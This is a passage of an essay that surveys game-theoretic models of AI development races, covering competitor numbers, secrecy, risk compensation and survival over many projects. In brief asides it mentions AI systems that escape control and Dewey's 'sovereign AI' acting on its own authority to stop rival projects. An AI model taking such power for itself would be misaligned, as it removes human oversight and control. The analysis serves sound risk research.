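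The risk also depends on what rivals know about each other's capabilities. Rivals compete less when they can see that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they can see that they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with η at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They describe the space race as a case where public knowledge was dangerous, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957 and the United States, which was close behind, gave its delayed satellite programme new priority. So if AI progress does make races more decisive, openness about who is ahead could start to increase risk instead of reducing it.

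The danger is greater still if the losing team's systems can also cause a disaster, as they can when both teams run risky tests. Each team then relies partly on the other's caution and is less cautious itself. When safety depends equally on both teams, η is 0.9 and neither team knows its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives 55% of the safety that the teams would choose if only the winner's safety mattered (unless they would have chosen full safety anyway). A race in which either team can cause a disaster seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner can, since several laboratories train powerful systems at once.

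### When the team behind gambles

In the two-team case, the laggard never wins, because the leader cuts its own safety just enough to prevent that. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can also wait until it has learned to make the technology safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which again measures enmity and is less than 1.

The laggard's choice is easiest to see in a simplified version where it is sure to lose if it waits. Let *p* be the chance that a hurried attempt wins and δ the chance that it causes a disaster. The laggard does better to gamble if

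$$\frac{p}{\delta}>\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

An attempt with a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster has a win-to-disaster ratio of 1.5. The laggard holds back if *e* is 0.3, because it needs a ratio above 2.3, but goes ahead if *e* is 0.6, because it then needs a ratio above only 0.67.

The full model gives a similar pattern. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard does deploy it, and the leader may take greater risks in response, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, because the laggard no longer needs a desperate gamble to compete. In the two-team case, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the teams are tied.

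Progress could increase the number of desperate laggards. If AI becomes so powerful that even a second-rate system gives its owner a chance of winning, *p* rises for laboratories that would once have given up. But if a wider gap leaves them unable to win, *p* falls and they drop out.

### A prize much smaller than the danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows that developers may race even when winning would benefit them far less than a catastrophe would harm them. In his model, each of *N* developers chooses how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the system stronger, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Each developer loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains π from winning, so at π = 0.1 a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

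The most permissive developer alone determines the danger. Anyone more careful is giving up a chance of winning without making the world any safer, so in equilibrium (restricting attention to cases where nobody chooses at random) all of them allow the same amount of freedom. If the risk rises in a straight line with freedom and does not reach its maximum, the best equilibrium has a chance of catastrophe of

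$$P=\left[1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1},$$

where α measures decisiveness. At α = 3, a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time. At α = 30, it wins 95% of the time.

With two developers and π = 0.1, the formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe at α = 3 and 42% at α = 30. A single developer with the same values would take no risk. The 7% and 42% figures are for the most favorable equilibrium, and it is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible.

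The formula gives a way to check whether a growing prize strengthens the incentive. At α = 3, raising π from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of catastrophe from 7% to 23%, and raising π to 1 increases the chance to 33%. However, π measures the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If better AI makes everyone richer, including those who lose the race, everyone also has more to lose, and π may not change. A growing prize makes the race more dangerous only if the gap between winning and losing grows faster than the gap between surviving and not surviving.

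The developer that values victory most sets the level of risk for everyone else. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. That attitude corresponds to π = 0, though Compton later agreed to proceed if the chance of destroying the earth was below about three in a million. But a developer with a π of 0 changes nothing if its rival has a π of 0.5.

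### More competitors

If AI becomes cheaper to build, more developers might enter the race. In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two developers and becomes less likely as more join, provided that no developer values victory more than they fear the catastrophe. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42% with two developers to 39% with three and 21% with ten. This is because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while being killed is just as bad however many others die.

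A year later, Polborn co-authored the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which more firms make things worse. The main difference is that the firms now share a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative.

For example, suppose that building AGI brings a 20% chance that every firm loses 10 and an 80% chance that one firm wins 8. With three equal firms, each expects to gain 0.13. With four, each expects to lose 0.4, so all of them would be better off if nobody built it. But each firm keeps racing, because a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the 20% risk and can't win the prize, so it expects to lose 2.

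In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on whether the number of firms in the market is above or below the critical size. So knowing that progress is attracting investment is not enough to tell whether the risk will rise.

These disagreements make an increase in the number of rivals the least certain of the ways progress might strengthen the incentive. It is also unclear whether progress adds rivals at the frontier, because reaching any fixed level of capability can become cheaper while matching the leading laboratory becomes more expensive.

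### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The models so far use illustrative numbers to show the direction of incentives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up laboratories. He studies a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower delays the end of the period but gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability.

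In the main scenario, three laboratories race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff, without counting anyone else's losses, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. Even developers who cared only about their own payoffs would therefore want to go far more slowly, as long as the others did too.

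Gan calculates how much hazard a laboratory must be able to avoid before it accepts another month of delay. Under the common rule this hurdle is just the monthly discount rate *r*, which reflects the cost of getting paid later. For a laboratory racing against *N* − 1 others, it is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where κ measures how much an earlier finish helps, and π is now the prize's share of everything that is at stake for the industry. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because of the hazard externality: each laboratory pays the full cost of its own delay but counts only one *N*th of the danger that its speed adds. The second term comes from the contest, because a head start takes the prize away from rivals.

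With three laboratories and Gan's numbers, a month of delay is worthwhile under the common rule if it cuts the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing laboratory would need a cut of about 8.3 points, of which 7.5 are due to the contest. This gap doesn't require a winner-take-all race. At Gan's value of κ, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize.

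| Who decides | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three racing, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing (main scenario) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
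| Three racing, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the added risk comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the chance drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes amplify each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger will run more risk for the same prize.

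These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the three laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. He therefore assumed the speed of the race and calculated how much a common rule would slow it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it only to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%.

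Gan's model also says when one laboratory's speed encourages the others. Suppose every laboratory has a business worth *B* if it survives, and the winner gets an extra prize Π. Starting from a level race, a rival's extra speed makes a laboratory want to go faster if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B}>N(N-2).$$

This is always true with two laboratories. With three, it is true only if the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business, and with four, more than eight times. So if progress raises the prize faster than it raises the value of coming second, laboratories that once ignored a rival's acceleration will start to match it. But the condition applies only to small changes from a tie, and three laboratories with Gan's chosen values are exactly on the boundary.

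One surprising result is that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would not help to win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so the laboratory would have to count all the danger its research added. Together, these effects remove both terms that separate racing from the common rule. Publishing findings is different from revealing who is ahead, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found could intensify a decisive race.

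In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, laboratories would have reasons to keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever appeared. The result still shows that the pressure comes from private advantage and that the danger alone would not produce it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect progress to intensify competition is that AI can help build better AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an "intelligence feedback loop", an idea from Korinek and Vipra. A laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version, so its lead may widen until no one can catch up. If that happens, a small advantage today is worth much more than it seems.

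Gan's growth path shows how large the effect could be. He assumes that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Capability runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and it takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway. If a second laboratory follows the same path three months behind, then after six months the leader is at 0.10 and the follower at 0.04, a gap that customers might barely notice. When the leader finishes, the follower is at about 0.5, so the same three-month lead now gives a capability gap about nine times as large.

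In Gan's formula for the contest, a month's head start improves the odds of winning equally at any stage. If the odds depended instead on the gap in capability, a laboratory would have even more reason to hurry before the period of fast progress began.

In Gan's model, if AI research accelerates more sharply, the takeoff period also becomes shorter, which concentrates the same total danger in fewer months. Hurrying then spares a laboratory more time at dangerous levels, so it has less reason to slow down. With κ held constant, racing laboratories devote 33% of their computing power to capability research if the period would take 36 months at Gan's standard pace, 50% if it would take 18, and 95% (the maximum) if it would take 12 or 9.

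Safety research might speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when two firms can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Their firms can pace, which means holding capability to a speed that safety work can match, or race ahead and risk a disaster. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the leading system is ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the top speed of development. (This *g* is not the gain in the earlier examples.) If firms respond only to the current state of the race, they can't keep pacing from a level start when

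$$\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

and they can't race forever from every position when λ is above (1 − *g*)α. Between the two limits, either outcome is possible.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 1.2 is enough to rule out an endless race. If AI then doubles the top speed of capability research and does nothing for safety research, the limits rise to 1.5 and 3, measured in the same units of time, and a hazard of 1.2 is no longer enough to support pacing at all. If safety research also doubles its speed, the limits become 1 and 2, and the firms might either race or pace themselves. Restraint weakens here even when both kinds of research speed up equally, because the profits from racing arrive twice as fast while the hazard per unit of time stays the same.

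The hazard may not stay the same, however. If faster development also doubled the hazard, to 2.4, balanced acceleration would leave the firms where they started, with pacing still possible and endless racing still ruled out. The feedback loop strengthens the incentive only if it raises the gains from speed by more than it raises the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new systems become visible to rivals only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, and makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of hazard. A laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research has an obvious reason to keep it private for longer.

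### Why progress might calm the race

Fudenberg and Koh describe the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, meaning that firms make their decisions only once. A static model can show that a narrower lead or a larger prize is more dangerous, but not that leads narrow or prizes grow as AI improves. Several forces could instead widen leads or shrink prizes.

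The feedback loop may itself create a lead so large that the race ends. In the two-team case, once Δ reaches η, the leader can choose full safety and still win, and the chance of disaster is zero. A laboratory whose systems do most of its research might reach that lead quickly. So the argument from AI-driven research seems to imply a strong incentive while the lead is still in doubt and a weaker one after somebody has clearly won. The later drop helps little if most of the danger comes in the first stage. And if *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right about hostile laggards, a leader is secure only when its rivals no longer have a chance worth gambling on.

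Firms may also prefer to let somebody else go first. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can deploy a possibly unsafe system immediately or test it and deploy later. Deploying first wins customers, but it also shows the rival whether this kind of system is safe, since the two firms' technologies are similar. For a given first-mover advantage, both firms deploy immediately when the probability of an unsafe system is relatively low, although their joint profits would be higher if they waited. At higher probabilities, firms hold back too much, each hoping to learn from the other's trial. When the probability is higher still, neither deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate.

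This supports the view that danger eventually restrains competitors, but it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a product that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that escapes control or a pathogen that spreads, because there may be no second trial. Tan notes that standard investment theory likewise recommends waiting when mistakes are costly, but that theory assumes a firm can lose only what it invested. Waiting protects a cautious firm much less if a rival's mistake would destroy it too.

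The most promising objection is that the great prize may not exist. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would let a country dominate the losers. If competitors can copy an advance within months, the winner's advantage is temporary and the race is worth much less. Polborn's formula illustrates the difference. Suppose a 20-year lead would be worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, so that π is 0.1, but the lead lasts only six months. If a lead's value is proportional to its length, π falls to 0.0025. With two rivals and α at 30, the chance of catastrophe then drops from 42% to about 2%.

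But even a short lead could be very valuable to someone who used it to cripple rivals, for instance by disabling their data centres. Developers also act on what they expect to win, so a government that wrongly believed a six-month lead would give it permanent control would race as hard as one that was right. The objection can therefore weaken the incentive only if developers accept it.

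## The case that the incentive stays about the same

The incentive may also stay about the same as the technology improves. A developer that wants to beat its rivals cares mostly about how far ahead or behind it is, and a given lead can be worth as much between two powerful systems as between two weak ones. On this view, competitors have the same reason to take risks after each advance as they had before it.

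### What a lead is worth

In Polborn's contest, a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time when α is 3. This probability depends only on the ratio of their strengths, so it is the same for two crude chatbots as for two systems that outperform every human scientist. The prize may well grow. If a new generation of AI triples the size of the market, a 10% lead brings in three times as much money, but the developer also has three times as much to lose in a catastrophe, so *g*, the gain as a proportion of its position, stays the same.

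Economists often build the same idea into models of ordinary innovation. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) puts two firms on a technology ladder and assumes that a firm's profit depends on the gap between them, regardless of the date or how high the firm has climbed. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a model of the chipmakers Intel and AMD that likewise measures each firm's quality relative to the best chip on the market. These modelling choices show that the assumption is respectable, but not that it is true. Even if the value of a lead is constant, it can be small. AMD's market share never rose above 22% in the period when it had the faster product, and explaining this in the model requires a strong brand effect.

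The desire for an advantage also differs from the desire for wealth because rivals can erase an advantage by matching it. In the classic arms race, as an essay in Time describes it, both sides spend money on more weapons and neither gains on the other. An extra dollar may matter less to people once they are rich, but a laboratory that has just lost its lead wants a new one as much as it wanted the old one.

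### The simplest assumption

Some people will assume a constant rate because nobody has measured a trend. That is sensible for the next few AI projects, but over many projects it is a much stronger claim than it looks.

Being unsure whether risk will rise or fall can imply a very different chance of survival from believing it will stay constant. Suppose the first project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the risk stays at 5%, the chance of surviving 100 projects is 0.6%. If it shrinks by a tenth with each project, the chance is 60%, and if it grows by a tenth each time, the chance is zero. Someone who considers these last two cases equally likely should therefore expect about a 30% chance of survival, roughly fifty times the chance under constant risk.

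### Survival after many projects

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, describes what follows if the risk does not go away. A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If every AI project carries some risk *p* of a catastrophe from such a takeoff, and the projects are independent of one another, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

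$$S_n=(1-p)^n.$$

At *p* = 5%, the chance of survival is 60% after 10 projects, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. Halving *p* roughly doubles the number of projects it takes to reach each figure, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero unless something ends the period of risk.

Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end it:

- international coordination, in which governments jointly control dangerous projects
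- a sovereign AI, meaning an AI that acts on its own authority to prevent them
- an AI-empowered project, whose human operators use AI to do the same
- some other decisive technological advantage

A strategy also has to work even if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and even if many projects can't or won't pay for robust control of their systems. If the temptation to skimp on that control never fades, a strategy can't depend on waiting for all developers to become careful.

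Three of the four routes would give one party enough power to stop everybody else. This is a problem for routes meant to end a race, because that power gives parties another reason to race. A sovereign AI and an AI-empowered project also require somebody to complete a powerful AI project first, with whatever risk that carries.

### What a brief reduction in risk buys

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model that counts centuries instead of projects. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses it to ask how much it is worth to reduce the risk of human extinction for a while. Each century of human life has a value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − *r*, and then enjoys that century plus a future worth as much as the one it faced before. Writing *W* for the value of the future,

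$$W=(1-r)(v+W), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures *v* + *W*, which equals *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever the starting risk. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating the risk for a century is worth only one more century, because the people it saves face the old risk again in the next one.

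The same arithmetic applies to AI projects. If each project carries a 5% risk, the world survives an average of 19 projects. Making one project perfectly safe raises that average to 20. A pause that ends with nothing changed, or a safeguard that works on only one generation of models, provides about the same benefit.

Longer-lasting measures do better, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century. Safety work that lowers risk for only one century is worth little if the risk stays constant, but a great deal if the danger is about to end anyway. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

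Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon, because people who think it is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, much like Dewey's sovereign AI, and that is a large omission for a question about AI.

It also matters whether the risk accumulates with time or with each project. Ord's risk accumulates with time, like the state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Dewey's is a transition risk, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls "step risk". If a treaty will end the danger in 2050, halving the rate of new projects until then halves the number of risks taken. But if the danger ends only after the fiftieth project, when engineers have learned enough, slowing down delays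 the end of the danger without changing the odds of disaster.

### A race with a constant gain

Neither Dewey's model nor Ord's gives anybody a choice about how much risk to run. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh hold the gain from progress constant and let two firms choose. A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns

$$\pi=e^{\alpha A-\beta B}, \qquad \alpha>\beta>0.$$

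With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 raises its profit by 22%, wherever the two firms started. If its rival advances by 0.1, the firm loses about 10%. If both advance together, both gain about 11%. Fudenberg and Koh chose this form to keep the mathematics simple, so it isn't evidence that real gains are constant, but it is useful for showing what decides the outcome if they are.

The outcome depends on the hazard and on the speed of safety progress, *g* (again a fraction of the top speed of development, not the gain). In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ while the leading firm is ahead of safety and zero otherwise, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. This is harsher than the model in *Racing to Ruin*, where the risk ends when both firms stop.

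When two firms are level with each other and with safety, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) with no risk if they pace, or at α − β with a hazard λ if they race. Pacing is better for both when λ exceeds the extra growth from racing, (1 − *g*)(α − β), which explains the lower of the two limits given earlier.

The upper limit comes from a firm whose rival races no matter what. If the firm slows to the speed of safety for a moment, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids λ. The rival advances either way, so β doesn't affect the firm's choice, and slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − *g*)α. The two limits differ by (1 − *g*)β, the extra benefit a firm gets when its rival slows down too.

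| What can last | Hazard if safety moves at half of top speed | Hazard if safety moves at 90% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | below 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Only pacing | above 1 | above 0.2 |

In the middle row, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a slightly stronger firm could slow down while its rival keeps racing. Its payoff is 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448, only 1.5% more, if it races at once. It would do better by slowing if it expected the rival to keep a safe pace after catching up. So two firms that would both prefer a safe pace can race forever because each expects the other to race.

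In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to wait while the follower races to catch up, before the two advance together. If safety is too far behind, waiting means so much lost growth and continued danger that the leader prefers to race and keep its lead. A high hazard can therefore support pacing between firms that start near the safe level, but it may not bring a firm that is far past that level back to it.

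Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Patience matters only if the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, since a patient firm gives more weight to the worse dangers later in the race. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which encourages it, but also narrows its growth advantage over pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect outweighs the first under their assumptions. Even so, when the hazard rises linearly with capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety progress gets to the speed of development.

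Firms can also base their behaviour on the past, for example by agreeing to pace and threatening to race for ever if anyone breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh allow non-exponential profits in this case. As long as the hazard stays at or below (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is possible if and only if it pays each firm at least as much as racing at every future level of capability. If the gain is constant, the comparison comes out the same at every level. If the gain grew, a single future level at which racing paid better would rule out permanent pacing from the start.

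However, a regulator who sees two firms cooperating cannot assume that they are cooperating on safety. In part of the middle region, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns developing ahead of safety, with one holding back while the other takes the risk.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The harm from secrecy depends on the hazard. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can hide new systems, a rival sees a system only when its owner deploys it, after a lag *L*. The system also starts to earn money and cause danger at that point. A firm that races secretly can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone responds.

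Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit. It can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit, because racing is then too dangerous even against a rival that never reacts. Between the limits, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. One unit of time is how long a firm racing against a stationary rival takes to multiply its profit by about seven. Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

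This gives selfish firms a reason to let in outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a laboratory, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. Shortening the lag never hurts in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster detection could tempt suspicious firms to wait for proof. The results differ because firms in this model can slow down and speed up again at will, and neither doubts that the other is rational. An inspection scheme for real laboratories would have to cope with such doubts.

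### One project and the next

Dewey's curve is steep because it treats each project's risk as independent. Real projects share methods, staff and published research, so they may well be safe or dangerous together. Suppose there is an even chance that the common method is harmless and an even chance that each project using it carries a 10% risk. The first project then has a 5% risk, as in the example above, but the chance of surviving 50 projects is 50% instead of 8%. After 20 safe projects, the method is probably harmless, and the estimated risk of the next project has fallen to about 1% without any improvement in safety.

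Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a single mean is misleading when the underlying probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A 5% average risk could describe a world where every project is moderately dangerous or one where most are harmless and a few are lethal, and those two worlds have very different prospects. Bates puts the overall risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, far lower than many other estimates, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

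But surviving earlier steps can also mean that the next one is riskier. In Polborn's model, giving an AI more freedom eventually causes a catastrophe, at a point nobody knows. Suppose that point is equally likely to lie on any of ten steps. The first step carries a 10% risk. Developers who have survived five steps face a 20% risk on the sixth, and those who have survived eight face a 50% risk on the ninth. Whether a good safety record should raise or lower the estimated risk depends on whether the next system resembles the earlier ones. The record is reassuring if the next system is a slightly larger version of a familiar model, but it may be very weak evidence of safety if the system can do something none of its predecessors could.

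Developers can also change the risk they face. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that waits and learns can make its later attempt safer than an earlier one would have been. Outside events can change the risk for every project at once, so the risks of projects in the same period are not independent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that war or just worse relations between major powers could make coordination much harder, and that a breakdown in relations might increase technological competition between nations.

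A constant gain does not commit developers to racing. In the worked example, a developer offered a 30% gain at every step stopped at the tenth because the hazard had grown. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a similar result. When safety moves at half of top speed, a race is the only possible outcome at a hazard of 0.3, but firms cannot sustain perpetual racing at a hazard of 1.2, even though the profits at stake are the same. This comparison treats the hazard as fixed in each case. If it rose from 0.3 to 1.2 over time, firms might already be too far past the safe level to turn back.

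The argument from relative advantage is a fairly good reason to expect the gain to stay constant, but it gives no reason to expect the danger to. For the incentive to stay the same as systems become more powerful, safety methods would have to improve at exactly the rate that keeps the danger of each step constant.

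## Whether better safety methods lower the risk

The danger of each new AI system could stay constant, and not by coincidence, if developers responded to better safety methods by building more powerful systems. People on all sides accept that safety methods may improve, but they disagree about whether developers will keep the added safety or give it up to build more capable systems.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because protection has improved. A driver with better brakes can keep the extra safety margin or follow the car in front more closely. Similarly, a laboratory that learns to make its current model more reliable can release that model with less danger, or release a stronger one it would previously have held back.

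### The safety-performance tradeoff

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, illustrates the choice with a curve from a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. The curve shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A better safety method moves the whole curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But the developer can also pick a different point on the new curve, and competition may push the developer to build a system that performs much better but is no safer than before.

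Developers can't use a safety improvement to pursue more performance if they are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer that cares little about safety will probably be there already, so a better safety method only makes its system safer. A more careful developer has been holding back on performance, and may respond to a small improvement in safety by holding back less. The same method can therefore do more good when a reckless developer uses it than when a careful one does. The boundary might also move if safety research helps engineers invent more capable systems.

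### One developer's choice

A small model shows when a developer keeps the added safety. Let *C* be the capability of its system and *S* the quality of the available safety methods, and let the chance of catastrophe be *C*/*S*. Doubling *S* therefore halves the danger of any given system. A catastrophe is worth nothing to the developer, and survival is worth *u*(*C*). The developer chooses *C* to maximise

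$$u(C)\left(1-\frac{C}{S}\right),$$

which is the value of the outcome if all goes well, multiplied by the chance that it does. The result depends on how *u* changes with capability.

| Value of surviving with capability *C* | Quality of safety methods (*S*) | Capability chosen | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily: *u* = *C* | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Levels off: *u* = *C*/(1 + *C*) | 3 | 1 | 33% |
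| | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Something to lose: *u* = *C* + 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| | 4 | 1.5 | 37.5% |

If value rises steadily with capability, the developer doubles its system's capability whenever safety methods become twice as good, and the risk stays at 50%. Its average payoff also doubles, so it has a strong reason to pay for safety research even though the research doesn't lower the risk.

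If value levels off, better methods do lower the risk, though by less than an engineer would predict. If a developer kept *C* at 1 while *S* rose from 3 to 8, its risk would fall to 12.5%. Instead, the developer also raises *C*, so the risk falls only to 25%. The added capability cancels 60% of the reduction that the better methods would have brought.

In the last case, the extra 1 is what life without AI is worth to the developer. When *S* is 1 or less, the developer builds nothing and the risk is zero. Better safety methods increase the risk because they make building worthwhile.

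One formula covers all three cases. If *h* is the chance of catastrophe at the developer's best choice, then

$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon=\frac{C\,u'(C)}{u(C)},$$

where ε is roughly the percentage by which the developer's payoff rises when capability rises by 1%. The quality of safety methods doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the risk only by moving the developer to a level of capability where ε is different. With steady returns ε is always 1. When returns level off it shrinks as capability grows, and when the developer has something to lose it climbs towards 1. So the shape of the returns decides whether better safety methods lower the risk.

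Real developers probably have something to lose and a limit on what they can gain from more capability. Suppose *u* is *C* + 1 but *C* can't go above 2. Safety research then raises the risk at first, from zero at *S* = 1 to 25% at *S* = 2 and 40% at *S* = 5. After that the developer has nothing to gain from more capability, so further safety research lowers the risk, to 20% at *S* = 10 and 10% at *S* = 20.

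This rise and fall seems more realistic to me than any of the pure cases, but it's hard to tell where AI is in this pattern. If fear of catastrophe barely restrains laboratories today, better safety methods would give them little reason to build riskier systems, and most safety work should reduce the risk. Laboratories would be more likely to offset safety gains by building riskier systems once danger was the only thing stopping them from building extremely valuable ones.

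So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly how good its safety methods are. Suppose instead that returns level off and *S* rises from 3 to 4, but the developer believes it has risen to 15. The developer then picks a capability of 3 and runs a 75% risk, compared with 33% before the improvement. If it had known the true value of *S*, the risk would have fallen to 31%. A new safety method can therefore raise the risk if the developer overestimates it, and an accurate test of existing methods can lower the risk without improving any of them.

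### Adding a rival

Competition can keep ε high even when extra capability is useful only for beating a rival. Suppose the prize is fixed, so a developer alone in the market would gain nothing from a stronger system and would take no risk. Now suppose it has an equal rival, each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its capability, and either system could cause a catastrophe. When the two are tied, ε is one half. Both developers use all the progress in safety methods to compete on capability, so each still runs a one-third risk, and the combined chance of catastrophe stays at 56%.

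This result depends on capability itself being dangerous. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online guide to a similar model, starts with developers that buy safety and performance separately, so a stronger system is no harder to make safe. When safety becomes cheaper, they buy more of both. When performance becomes cheaper, they buy more performance but no more safety, because a developer that spent the savings on safety would protect its rival as much as itself, and the rival could use its own savings to win.

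For example, suppose two equal developers are racing, and each can spend on safety to improve its odds of avoiding a disaster. Each one-point improvement, such as from 5 to 1 to 6 to 1, costs 1% of the prize. Under the guide's formulas, each developer chooses odds of about 5.5 to 1, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. If better methods halve the cost, each chooses odds of about 8.5 to 1 and the chance falls to 20%. The risk falls even though both developers cut their safety spending by almost a quarter. If they had kept spending the same amount, it would have fallen to 16%.

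### A safety tax that rises and falls

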